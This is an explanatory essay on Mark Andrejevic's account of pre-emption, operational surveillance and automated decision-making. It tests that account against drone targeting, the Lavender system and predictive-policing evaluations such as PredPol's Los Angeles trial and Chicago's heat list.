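# Mark Andrejevic on pre-emption and operational control by automated systems

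## What does Andrejevic mean by pre-emption, and how does it differ from deterrence?

Mark Andrejevic is Professor of Media Studies at Monash University in Australia and a chief investigator at the ADM+S research centre. His profile on the centre's site, *Mark Andrejevic*, lists surveillance and popular culture as the main themes of his research on digital media. He came to surveillance through popular culture, specifically reality television. In an interview, Sylvia and Andrejevic's *The Future of Critique* (2016), he explains that the shows themselves never interested him much and that he used them to study an economy that runs on information about people.

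Andrejevic contrasts pre-emption with earlier surveillance, which deterred people who knew they were being watched. He describes automated systems that gather data on everybody, predict what someone is about to do and trigger a response before it happens, whether or not that person knows about the surveillance.

Andrejevic developed the idea of pre-emption over about five years. In *The Droning of Experience*, Andrejevic (2015) treated the military drone as the pattern for any device that senses, analyses and responds at a distance, and noted a shift from identifying targets to pre-empting them. In *To Preempt a Thief*, Andrejevic (2017) applied the idea to policing and contrasted it with deterrence at length. A 2019 article, *Automating Surveillance*, extended it to automated monitoring in general, including in shops and smart cities. The book *Automated Media* (2020) made pre-emption part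 of a larger account of how automated data collection leads to automated processing and then to automated decisions. In the same year, Andrejevic, Dencik and Treré compared the idea with how two British police organisations used their data, in *From pre-emption to slowness* (2020). Other scholars still draw on the idea. Fitzgerald (2025), for example, cites Andrejevic's 2019 article in *Death by Data*, an account of computer-driven state violence.

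### The prison tower

A famous model of the older kind of surveillance is the panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Its cells form a ring around a central tower, from which a superintendent can see into every lit cell. The inmates can see the tower, but they can never tell whether anyone inside is watching them. The French philosopher Michel Foucault took the panopticon as the model for what he called discipline, a form of control that works because people who may be under observation learn to regulate themselves.

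Andrejevic stresses a feature of the design that is easy to miss. The superintendent hides, but the tower must not. It has to stand in plain view, since the sight of it does the work, and once the inmates have learned their lesson the superintendent could in principle go home. Bentham wanted the least watching and the least punishment that would still get results. Shopkeepers apply the same economy when they fix smoked plastic domes to the ceiling, and so do police forces that park an empty patrol car by the road with a uniformed mannequin inside. (It slows the traffic, Andrejevic remarks, at least for a while.)

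Deterrence requires the person under observation to notice the sign, understand what behaviour it calls for, and care about the consequences. Andrejevic cites the surveillance scholar Bart Simon's point that people who are blind, ignorant or irrational would therefore be immune to the panopticon.

### One garage, three strategies

Andrejevic distinguishes between deterrence, prevention and pre-emption, which ordinary English uses interchangeably. Thefts from cars in a parking garage, an example close to one of his own, illustrate the differences.

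Suppose the owner of a garage hangs a camera over the ramp, with a sign beneath it. A thief comes in, sees the camera, decides that a laptop isn't worth the risk of arrest, and leaves. The owner has deterred the thief by making him expect punishment. This can work even if the camera isn't connected, as long as the thief believes it is.

Prevention, in Andrejevic's usage, means changing the conditions that lead people to steal. To prevent car break-ins, a city asks why people commit them and then addresses poverty, schooling or jobs. This takes years, and most of the work happens far from the garage.

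With pre-emption, the police act on a forecast that thefts are likely in this garage this afternoon. They send a patrol, which stops the thief at the car door. They do not address the causes of theft or rely on the thief noticing anything.

Something like this happened in Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur. In the *New York Times* account that Andrejevic and colleagues use, officers followed a forecast to a parking structure and found two women peering into cars. They arrested the women for outstanding warrants and drug possession, not for theft, and nobody can say from this account whether a theft would have followed. A local newspaper's account, which Andrejevic had quoted in 2017, has an officer eating lunch in his patrol car when he sees two women trying to break into cars. The story became a staple of PredPol's publicity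 because the timing was so neat.

The garage example also shows that pre-emption and deterrence can be hard to separate in practice. A patrol car on the ramp may frighten off a thief who sees it, in which case it has worked by deterrence, regardless of what sent it there. Andrejevic's distinction concerns how a measure takes effect, and a single patrol can deter and pre-empt at the same time.

Andrejevic also doesn't keep the terms entirely separate. In the summary of *Pre-emption*, a chapter of *Automated Media*, he places "strategies of deterrence" under prevention, alongside economic and social programmes, apparently because both work on the reasons for an act before anyone commits it. Elsewhere he treats deterrence as the main thing that pre-emption replaces. The most workable reading is that pre-emption differs from prevention because it doesn't ask about causes, and from deterrence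 because the target's own mind plays no part in it.

Prediction belongs with pre-emption in both contrasts. In *Automating Surveillance*, Andrejevic says comprehensive data collection carries the promise that it "will allow prediction and pre-emption to replace deterrence". Pre-emption depends on prediction because the patrol needs a forecast to know which garage to go to and when. The promise describes what the builders and buyers of these systems hope for, and Andrejevic calls the total capture of information impossible as an actual endpoint.

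### Who gets the forecast

Deterrence also depends on a picture of the future. Andrejevic's favourite example is the Cold War, which he reads through the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. Planners repeatedly modelled a nuclear exchange. The models showed ruin on both sides, the people who could have fired first took that into account, and the war did not happen. Andrejevic and colleagues also discuss the "Daisy" advertisement that Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran against Barry Goldwater in the 1964 US presidential election. They read it as implying that Goldwater could not take the imagined catastrophe to heart and act rationally on it. Deterrence would stop working with such a person in office.

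Predictive policing also simulates a future, but the forecast goes to the police, not to the thief, who may not know it exists and doesn't need to. Andrejevic and colleagues write that simulations "represent things" under deterrence, while under pre-emption "they do things". The Cold War model worked by influencing an opponent's calculations, whereas a predictive model triggers action by whoever holds the data. For example, a patrol leaves the station, a retailer ships a parcel that nobody has ordered yet, or a drone fires.

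In deterrence, the target does the forecasting by imagining the punishment, whereas in pre-emption somebody else forecasts what the target will do. Most of the other differences follow from this one. Bentham's prison needed very little actual watching, because inmates couldn't tell when they were being watched. Pre-emption needs more, because the system will miss any event that leaves no trace in the data, and every miss becomes an argument for collecting more. Secrecy also becomes useful. Bentham's tower had to be visible to deter inmates, but hidden sensors suit a forecaster well because they record how people behave when they are not on their guard.

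Pre-emption and deterrence also differ in timing. Deterrence can postpone a bad event for as long as the threat holds, whereas pre-emption requires someone to act on the event today. This action never ends, because each day brings new forecasts and better data produces more of them. In nuclear deterrence, two powers held each other in check, but in pre-emption as Andrejevic describes it, only the side with the data exerts force.

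Andrejevic's comparison idealises the Cold War, as he partly acknowledges when he notes that the era preferred threats to fighting "at least in theory" while proxy wars went on around the world. Pre-emptive strikes are also far older than data mining. These points do little to weaken the distinction between deterrence and pre-emption, but they count against treating it as a clean break between two eras, as some of his phrasing encourages readers to do.

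### A target nobody can deter

Deterrence takes fewer resources than pre-emption, which needs endless data and patrols. Andrejevic argues that the people in charge are giving up deterrence because they no longer believe in the kind of person it requires. Pre-emption, in the words of the 2020 article, marks deterrence's "anticipated failure".

Andrejevic's main example is the long-running television programme *Cops*, which follows American police officers as they answer calls. He draws on the media scholar Elayne Rapping, who contrasted the programme with an older idea of the criminal as someone with a history, whom experts could study and perhaps reform. The suspects on *Cops* have no such history, and they misbehave even with a camera crew in front of them. Rapping saw the same portrayal in news coverage of terrorists, whom nobody expects to reason with or rehabilitate. If the people who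 threaten us are like this, a visible camera will not deter them.

Pre-emption, as Andrejevic describes it, does not require an explanation of why people act as they do. In 2015 Marie Harf, a US State Department spokeswoman, said that the country could not kill its way out of the war with Islamic State and should look to root causes. Critics on the right mocked the idea as "jobs for jihadis". Andrejevic finds a milder form of this disregard for causes in the mathematics of predictive policing. PredPol's scientists borrowed some of that mathematics from models of earthquake aftershocks, which warnings cannot deter.

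A television format and a political insult show how people picture offenders, but they do not show that offenders are beyond deterrence. Andrejevic mostly makes the safer claim that pre-emptive systems aim at those "assumed to be impervious" to discipline. Nothing in the Santa Cruz story suggests that the two women would have kept peering into cars if a patrol car had been in view. He has also been careful about the wider idea behind this, a decline in what he calls symbolic efficiency, the power of symbols and stories to move people. In the 2016 interview he called his diagnosis "a really broad claim" and said he would not claim it was true in every instance.

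Once somebody accepts the assumption, though, they have no reason to wait. Warnings cannot deter the threat and it will not go away by itself, so the time to act is as soon as anyone can see it coming. Andrejevic calls this "pure imminence". An imminent threat is ordinarily one that is about to happen, but under pure imminence any threat that someone can predict counts as imminent, however far off it is: "If it can be known, that is enough to render it actionable." The 2020 article gives the example of a person who is likely to commit a terrorist act at some unknown date. On this logic, the authorities should act against that person now.

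Better prediction therefore produces more emergencies, even if the world has become no more dangerous. Andrejevic adds the condition that acting must carry little risk for whoever acts. Someone who takes a risk by striking has to consider whether the strike is worth it, and he thinks drones have encouraged the belief that nobody needs to consider this. Urgency on this scale leaves little room to argue about alternatives, which is the source of his political worries. But pure imminence is a claim about where the logic of pre-emption leads. PredPol's forecasts looked ten to twelve hours ahead, which is imminence in a fairly traditional sense.

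### Do people still behave when someone is watching?

Jon Penney, a law professor at York University in Canada, has spent about ten years measuring what people do when they learn of surveillance. His book *Chilling Effects* (2025) is about the self-censorship that follows. In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026), an essay on the site Schneier on Security, he and the security technologist Bruce Schneier apply the idea to AI. They expect systems that will spot someone littering or jaywalking, notify the offender and issue the fine at once. In an example they give from Beijing, a face-recognition system picked out a man with unpaid loans at an intersection, and a large electronic billboard nearby then displayed his face, name and ID number. They also quote Larry Ellison of the technology company Oracle: "Citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and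 reporting." These systems seem to work as Bentham's tower was meant to, by making people aware that they may be watched, rather than by covert forecasting, though they can see much more.

Penney's evidence for chilling effects includes data as well as anecdotes. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he describes comparing traffic to Wikipedia articles before and after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by US agencies in 2013. Researchers at MIT made the same comparison for Google searches for sensitive terms and also found a chilling effect. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that views of privacy-sensitive material dropped in both the short and the long term.

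Penney, like Andrejevic, doubts that people respond to threats by calculating rationally. He thinks deterrence theory needs conditions that are often missing in real life, and that people under observation conform out of an ingrained social reflex, frequently without noticing. But Andrejevic treats deterrence as a form of discipline, in which a person takes in a threat and reasons about it. If Penney is right, watching can shape people who do no such reasoning, so deterrence could fail without discipline failing too.

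However, the Snowden findings are weaker evidence against Andrejevic's account than they look. They concern people reading Wikipedia and using search engines, who are hardly the implacable figures he describes. The surveillance had also been running in secret, and readers changed their habits when they heard about it. This fits his view that such programmes do not depend on public awareness and that any chilling effect is a by-product.

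Andrejevic had already given much the same reply in 2017, when he wrote that disciplinary practices had not disappeared and that awareness of comprehensive monitoring could well lead some people to police themselves. He said those effects are not the "defining purpose" of the new surveillance. *Automating Surveillance* repeats that the new forms join the old ones, although it allows that in some contexts they displace them. In his account, discipline also teaches the public to put up with the data collection. He classes the Chicago police's "heat list" of people likely to be involved in violence as disciplinary, because the police used it to send an officer to a young man's door to tell him that they were watching.

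This is a large concession, because if discipline persists and automated systems can serve it, the contrast with pre-emption no longer separates historical periods, or even machines. One camera can both scare a thief and supply data for a forecast. The spread of automated surveillance therefore doesn't show that institutions have given up on getting people to control themselves, and they may be getting more self-control from people. "Defining purpose" is also a weak basis for the distinction, since a man who sells the technology says its purpose is good behaviour. Andrejevic can still make the narrower claim, unaffected by Penney's research, that there is a way of controlling people that would work just as well if they never found out about it.

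Some of Andrejevic's readers have dropped the concession. Real Life's *Outside the tower* (2019), a commentary on the 2019 article, concludes that under automated surveillance disobedience will be impossible and our thoughts irrelevant. Andrejevic, by contrast, expects the systems to keep failing, and he worries that institutions will keep building them as though they could be made perfect.

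## How does data come to trigger action instead of describing the world?

Andrejevic calls surveillance "operational" when its output triggers an action. A visible camera in a parking garage can only warn a thief, whereas a forecast prompts a patrol and a phone signal can lead to a missile strike. In his 2019 article, he writes that automated surveillance "acts instead of displays or warns".

Automated systems can sometimes act on a picture of a face without anyone seeing the face. *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition* (2024), a study of how the law treats images, describes how the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven used facial recognition on Australian customers who filled in surveys on a tablet. The system estimated each customer's age and gender and turned the face into a template that a computer could compare with others. If matching templates turned up within twenty-four hours,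 it flagged the survey answers as possibly not genuine. The software blurred the pictures whenever staff viewed them.

### Images that work

In *Phantom Images* (2004), and in the *Eye/Machine* films that the essay accompanied, the German filmmaker Harun Farocki called pictures like these operational images, which "do not represent an object, but rather are part of an operation". The films include footage from missiles and robots, with arrows and green boxes marking what the software is tracking. The artist Trevor Paglen points out in *Operational Images* (2014) that these marks are there for human viewers, since a machine can follow a moving object without them. After six months of looking for newer examples, he concluded that machines rarely produce a version for people any more.

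Ordinary photographs can also be used in such operations. The company Clearview AI collects about 1.5 billion online images a month, which may include holiday pictures that people posted for friends. It turns every face in these images into a code that police can search.

Andrejevic seems not to have taken the idea from the filmmaker Farocki, whom neither his 2015 essay on drones nor his 2019 article cites. The 2019 article draws instead on the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who wrote of the dream of a language that would affect the world directly, without passing through meaning. Andrejevic thinks machine language promises this, because running a command performs the action it specifies. Two years later he was using Farocki's term. In *Seeing Like a Border* (2021), Andrejevic and the media scholar Zala Volcic argue that automated sensing collapses the image as a representation into the image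 as an operation.

Farocki and Andrejevic value operational images differently. Farocki took the word "operational" from the critic Roland Barthes, according to *The Labor of Authorship*, an essay on his early writing. Barthes's example was a woodcutter, who "speaks the tree" he is felling instead of speaking about it. This idea appealed to Farocki, and *Harun Farocki and the Work of Images* connects his interest to frustration with how many images signify things and do no work. Andrejevic fears the loss of meaning, because people can dispute what a picture shows before anyone acts on it, and he thinks politics needs that chance for dispute.

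He also presents his account as a supplement to the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's essay on "control societies". Deleuze thought that prisons, schools and factories, which trained people inside their own walls, were giving way to a looser control that follows people around and keeps adjusting. He described a city, imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where residents open doors and barriers with an electronic card that might not work on a particular day. Andrejevic adds that such control can take effect without meaning anything to the person the barrier stops.

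### From sensors to responses

In *Automated Media*, Andrejevic calls the path from automated collection to automated decisions a "cascading logic of automation". Phones, cameras and cars record far more than people could read, so using the records requires automated sorting. The sorting then produces more results than staff can handle, or produces them too fast for anyone to consider, which increases the pressure to automate the response too.

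*Pandemic Lessons* (Andrejevic and Volcic, 2021) examines this shift in the response to COVID-19. Symptoms appeared late, so anybody might be a carrier, and the virus could spread wherever people met. Keeping everyone at home was ruinous for the economy. Letting people move about more safely required tracking contacts, distances and symptoms across whole populations, which human staff could not have done unaided.

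The volume of data makes automated processing almost unavoidable. Automated response is more of a choice, because an organisation can let software sort its records and still have employees decide what to do. Svensson (2020), in a review of *Automated Media*, objects to the cascade for this reason. He finds the metaphor somewhat deterministic and compares it to the anti-drug campaigns of his school days, which claimed that trying marijuana once led to heroin. In his own research on newsrooms, people kept negotiating over which tasks to automate and remained central to the work. He allows that journalism may not be representative.

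Svensson also complains that the book makes automated systems seem to always work perfectly. This is a little unfair, because Andrejevic's account depends on their failures, each of which becomes a reason to collect more data.

If an analyst predicts thefts from a theory about why people steal, repeated bad forecasts can discredit the theory. Data mining looks for correlations that nobody anticipated and doesn't need a theory of causes. Nobody can say in advance which records will matter, so a failed prediction can always be blamed on some record that the system didn't have.

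Finding suspects this way also requires data about everyone else, because a pattern can separate suspects from other people only if the database contains both. Andrejevic and Volcic cite a senior CIA official who wanted "to collect everything and hold on to it forever", instead of following the older practice of searching for something specific and discarding the rest.

Andrejevic uses "framelessness" to describe data collection with no prior decision about what is relevant. Without such a decision, there is no obvious reason to leave out a new kind of sensor, such as one that measures mood, or to monitor workers only inside the factory, as supervisors once largely did. Taken to its limit, framelessness would also remove the human point of view, because a person can absorb only so much information. Andrejevic thinks a partial viewpoint makes judgment possible, and he rejects the premise that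 judgment needs a complete picture. Svensson finds this part of the book very illuminating. A system that had to settle every possible case in advance would need infinite data or would have to exclude something that might matter.

Even criticism can increase the demand for data. In their 2022 work on facial recognition, Andrejevic and the education scholar Neil Selwyn discuss the backlash of 2020, when IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Much of the criticism concerned racial and gender bias. Andrejevic and Selwyn warn that developers could respond by making a less biased system, which might then seem acceptable. Facebook later promised to delete more than a billion face scans but kept the model it had built from them.

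### Surroundings that respond

A speed limit sign relies on drivers to slow down, but a network of self-driving cars could be built to stay under the limit whatever the passengers thought of it. Andrejevic calls the second approach "environmentality", a term he takes from Foucault's late lectures by way of the scholar Jennifer Gabrys. It means governing people by changing their surroundings, without training or persuading them. It belongs with the cascade because the surroundings that collect the data can also carry out the response.

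The self-driving network is a prediction, but Andrejevic and Volcic also give an example from shops, in which a facial recognition system detects someone on a watch list, alerts security and locks the doors. They call this an "operational enclosure" and note that "for the purposes of recognition and response no image need be produced".

Facial recognition also lets a building treat each visitor differently. *Granular biopolitics* (Andrejevic, O'Neill, Smith and colleagues, 2024) opens with an attorney who took her daughter to see the Rockettes at Radio City Music Hall in New York. A facial recognition system identified her, and the venue refused her entry. Its parent company reportedly kept a database of people who worked for law firms involved in legal action against it. Unlike a speed bump, which slows every car, this system changed the environment for one person in the crowd.

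The Radio City case is operational but hardly pre-emptive, since the company was enforcing a list and did not need to predict what the attorney would do. The article's wider evidence comes from security trade shows, where during the pandemic vendors promoted cameras that could check visitors' temperature or vaccination status. This is good evidence of what the industry hoped to sell, but weaker evidence of how the cameras performed once installed.

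Andrejevic, O'Malley and colleagues (2027) take the argument further in a forthcoming book, *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*. They argue that smart cameras are ending the scarcity of surveillance, so that people really are watched all the time. They expect this to allow mass "pattern-of-life" analysis, military analysts' term for studying a target's daily routines.

### Drones and target lists

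Andrejevic uses the military drone as his model of how data comes to trigger action. In his 2015 essay, he notes that the drone extends the senses over a distance and can watch an entire city around the clock. Software interprets what the sensors pick up, and the same system can strike. He also applies the model to phones. One company working on mood detection imagined a voice assistant that would detect that its owner was sad and recommend a comedy, along with an advertising campaign.

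Andrejevic's main military example is the signature strike, an attack on people whose behaviour fits a profile. The attackers don't need to know the targets' names or what they want or believe. He sees the same indifference to desires and beliefs in marketing that sorts customers by behaviour.

Militaries also use drones against people they have already identified. *Algorithmic predictions and pre-emptive violence* (Downey, 2023) discusses one such "decapitation strike", in which the US killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. In Downey's account of the Reaper drone, algorithms organise the collected data and flag a potential target to operators on the ground, who make the final decision. He suspects that the flag itself pushes them towards a strike, because the software has already narrowed a mass of video down to one object.

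The most detailed public dispute over AI-generated targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Fitzgerald quotes an Israeli military analyst who told the journalist Yuval Abraham in 2023 that the work "really is like a factory", with no time to examine a target closely. Superiors judged the unit by how many targets it generated. In 2024 Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to be militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they often spent about twenty seconds on a recommendation, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

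The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Both sides say a person is involved between the software's output and the strike, but they disagree about what that person does. Fitzgerald calls human oversight of such systems an illusion because they work at a speed and scale beyond human cognition. If Abraham's sources are right, that description fits the twenty-second checks, though it would not fit a review in which an analyst had the time and authority to reject the recommendation.

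Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Moore said that people checked the results.

Lavender, as Abraham describes it, also complicates Andrejevic's remark that identification "takes a back seat to data analytics". A signature strike can be carried out without knowing the target's name, but Lavender produced a list of names. It selected people by profile, and the military then used their identities to find them, often at home.

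### A profile can still be wrong

Andrejevic calls automated surveillance "post-representational", which invites an obvious objection. A target profile is a description of somebody, and the description may be false.

The American drone programme shows how serious the consequences can be when data triggers action. Fitzgerald recounts the work of Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst in Afghanistan in 2013, who supported a system that located people on a kill list through their mobile phones. Pods on the drones collected the phone data. According to a Pentagon report leaked in 2015, nearly 90 per cent of the people killed during one five-month period were not the intended targets. The system used a phone's location to find a person, but somebody else could be holding the phone or standing beside it.

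The problem of data triggering action is older than phones. During the Vietnam War, US aircraft dropped electronic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Bombers then attacked the places where the sensors picked up a signal, so a crew could hit the right spot without knowing who was there.

Andrejevic's own examples raise the same difficulty. MoodScope, a Microsoft project, inferred people's moods from how they used their phones, and its researchers said its accuracy rose from 63 to 93 per cent. Andrejevic argues that "mood" is only a placeholder, and that a company could drop it and predict directly how someone will respond to an advertisement. But the researchers had compared the phone data with moods that users reported, so the system was describing something. A version without moods would still make predictions that could be false.

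Downey's criticism of military AI depends on this possibility of error. Machine learning produces probabilities, but a missile strike based on them can't be undone. People also label the training images, many of which come from earlier conflicts, so the software learns to look for threats where its makers already expected them.

Data can describe and operate at the same time. The Harun Farocki Institut's *Which Operativity?* discusses circuit diagrams, which show how a machine works and can themselves carry a current. The term "post-representational" is therefore too strong. Andrejevic is more convincing when he says that a description no longer has to persuade anyone before it takes effect. This applies to a shop door that locks by itself, but less well to an air strike that an officer must approve, because the officer can still ask whether the description is true.

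Svensson also complains that *Automated Media* leaves it unclear whether Andrejevic is warning about a possible future or describing the present. He leans towards the second reading and says it would need more empirical evidence. For military targeting, that evidence would have to include how long reviewers spend on each recommendation, what they can see, and how often they reject one.

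## Does predictive policing bear him out?

Andrejevic's account of policing is easier to check against numbers than his account of military targeting. PredPol, the program he discusses most, went through a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Chicago's police let outside researchers evaluate their "heat list" of people likely to be involved in violence.

### Crime as an aftershock

PredPol divided a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and ranked them every day by how much crime it predicted in each. The top twenty in each police division went onto a map for patrol officers. A square ranked highly if it had a lot of crime over the past year. It also moved up for a while after each new crime, because burglars and car thieves often strike the same place again.

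Seismologists use the same mathematics for aftershocks. They call it a self-exciting point process, meaning that each event makes further events more likely for a time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a square at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate μ reflects the past year's crime in the square. The sum runs over every earlier crime there, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. On average each crime sets off θ more, and ω controls how fast the extra risk fades.

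Suppose, using invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.2. A burglary two days ago adds 0.3 × 0.2 × exp(−0.4), or about 0.04, so the expected rate rises to about 0.09 a day. After two weeks the same burglary adds less than 0.004.

The map changed slowly. In one Los Angeles division, 97 per cent of the algorithm's squares reappeared the next day, and 62 per cent were still there thirty days later. For the human analyst doing the same job, who followed the latest crimes more closely, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. Andrejevic and colleagues present PredPol as policing in the "nick of time", but most of its output was a fairly stable list of high-crime blocks.

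Andrejevic objects to the view of crime on which the model is based. Jeff Brantingham, the anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2010 that "in a sense, crime is just a physical process". Andrejevic suggests that "physical" here rules out society or the offender's own mind. He says the model treats people as billiard balls, though conscious ones. Unlike earthquakes, people can explain themselves, but a police force that models crime as an earthquake has no reason to ask them to.

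Using the equation doesn't require accepting this view. It fits just as well if a burglar thinks carefully and returns to a street because he succeeded there last time. Mohler and colleagues explain the effect of their patrols by deterrence. An offender sees the officer, decides to lie low, and commits no crime in the meantime. Pre-emption supposedly bypasses the target's mind, but this explanation depends on the offender noticing the officer and deciding to wait.

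Andrejevic's case is stronger on the causes of crime. Mohler and colleagues say their short-term disruption of crime doesn't replace long-term work on its root causes, but Andrejevic thinks this kind of policing is displacing that work. His example is a US federal grant programme that supported community crime prevention until 2004, when one centred on equipment and training replaced it. But that was years before PredPol, so forecasting software can't have caused the change.

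### The Los Angeles trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues tested the algorithm against human crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day the algorithm and an analyst both produced a map, and a random draw decided which one the officers would get. The maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds. They were told to spend spare time in the marked squares and to police them as they saw fit. Over the 510 days of the trial, the researchers counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

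The researchers checked accuracy on maps that officers never received, so that patrols could not affect the result. In the Southwest division, 4.7 per cent of crimes fell in the algorithm's squares, against 2.1 per cent in the analyst's. The algorithm was also more accurate in two divisions of Kent Police in England, with 9.8 per cent against 6.8 per cent in one and 6.8 per cent against 4.0 per cent in the other.

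These are good results for squares that covered about 1 per cent of Southwest and a tenth of 1 per cent of the Kent divisions. They look less impressive to an officer on patrol, because only about one Southwest square in a hundred had a crime during its twelve-hour shift. At forty squares a day, the Southwest test involved up to 4,680 squares over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell in them.

In 2017 Andrejevic quoted the trial's headline result of 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 per cent, compared with two fewer when people chose the squares. He correctly noted that the comparison was with a projection of crime without patrols. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime programmes, wrongly presents the 7.4 per cent as an improvement over analyst-directed patrols.

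Mohler and colleagues got the figure by comparing each day's crime with the number of minutes officers had spent in the squares. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week than the 58 they would have expected with no patrols. The estimate for analyst days was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The researchers did not test whether the two estimates differed, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

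In 2020 Andrejevic and colleagues called the developers' findings "correlational in nature", while CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research, rates the trial "Very Rigorous". Both descriptions are partly right. The accuracy tests were a proper experiment, and so was the random choice of map. But "correlational" is fair for the 7.4 per cent figure, because nobody randomised the patrol minutes. Officers have little time for the squares on a day full of emergency calls, so crime could be high and patrol time low even if the patrols did nothing.

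A simpler comparison relies only on the random assignment of days to the algorithm or the analyst. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial was too short to detect a difference of two crimes a week this way, so these figures don't show that the algorithm was useless, but they also give no evidence that it reduced crime more than the analysts did. Two of the paper's seven authors had founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.

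### Can a crime be both predicted and prevented?

Andrejevic and colleagues also argue, more generally, that nobody can accurately predict a crime and demonstrably prevent it at the same time. If a patrol goes to a garage and no theft follows, the patrol may have stopped one, or the forecast may have been wrong. The only exception they allow is catching someone in the act, as in Santa Cruz, but that example is weak because the arrests there were for warrants and drugs.

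For a single crime they are right. Likewise, no doctor can show that a particular vaccinated patient would otherwise have fallen ill. Researchers avoid this problem by comparing randomly assigned groups. If the police ignore the forecast on randomly chosen days, researchers can measure its accuracy on those days, then look for a drop in crime on the days when patrols follow it. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7 per cent of crimes when officers didn't have the map and 3.9 per cent when they did. Effective patrols would produce a fall like this, but chance could too.

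Crimes in such small areas are rare, so an experiment needs a very long time to detect an effect. A later randomised experiment in Philadelphia ran into this problem. Low numbers may also explain the result in Shreveport, Louisiana, where police used forecasts for whole blocks and property crime fell no further than under ordinary hot-spot policing. In *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood could not tell whether the idea had failed, the numbers were too small, or some districts had not carried out the plan.

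The paradox is a bigger problem in everyday use. A department that follows the software every day has no days without it for comparison, so it can count a burglary in a marked square as a correct forecast and a quiet night there as a successful patrol. Andrejevic and colleagues expect faith in these systems to replace rigorous testing.

### Chicago's heat list

Chicago's experience supports that expectation. The police department based the first version of its list on who had been arrested together. A person's score rose if they had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. It also rose if one of their co-arrestees had been arrested with such a victim. In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list and sent it to district commanders.

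Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Over the following year, those on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide rate fell, but it had already been falling before the list came out.

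Commanders had no specific guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed, nobody mentioned the list. The researchers suggest that some officers used it to find suspects after a shooting.

This fits neither of Andrejevic's categories well. He classed the list as disciplinary because an officer used it to warn a young man, but there is no sign that warnings made people on it safer. The list didn't pre-empt shootings either, and the model could not have pre-empted many homicides, since only 16 per cent of the next year's victims had any of the links it counted. If the researchers are right about the arrests, police ended up using a system for predicting violence to help with ordinary detective work.

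The department kept scoring people anyway. It had scored 399,412 by July 2018, the Chicago Office of Inspector General reported in *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got a score. Andrejevic had described the heat list as an old-fashioned way of narrowing down suspects, but it was becoming more like a way of monitoring a population.

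However, the range of data did not grow as Andrejevic would expect. The last version of the model dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation, and PredPol needed only the type, place and time of each crime. HunchLab, a rival program, fits his account better, since it used the locations of bars and churches, the schedules of home games and the phases of the moon.

The inspector general found Chicago's scores unreliable. The police department had left them unchanged for nearly two and a half years, and some records listed criminal activity dated after the person's death. One commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed 16 per cent as members. Nobody had evaluated versions two to five of the algorithm. In August 2019 the department still did not have a copy of it from the university that built it. The programme ended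 on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out.

### Why police forces gave up the early tools

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and their chief cited its cost during the pandemic. A year earlier, the department's inspector general could not determine whether the program reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the famous arrests took place, banned predictive policing in June 2020.

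In 2023 the Markup, a news site that investigates technology, compared 23,631 of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports from 2018. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half of one per cent. Plainfield's police had seldom used the forecasts, so patrols preventing crime can't explain the misses. The forecast squares are so small, though, that an algorithm can do better than a person and still be wrong nearly every time. In Los Angeles, it beat the analyst with a success rate not much higher than Plainfield's, at one in a hundred.

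The company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and a larger police-technology firm took on its engineers. Police forces had doubts about the benefits, faced public criticism and stopped paying, whereas in Andrejevic's account a system's failures become reasons to collect more data.

### The Border Patrol in 2026

The US Border Patrol has since built something much closer to what Andrejevic describes. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports on a nationwide network of licence-plate cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels. An algorithm searches the records for unusual journeys. Agents then tip off local police, who find a minor traffic offence and pull the driver over.

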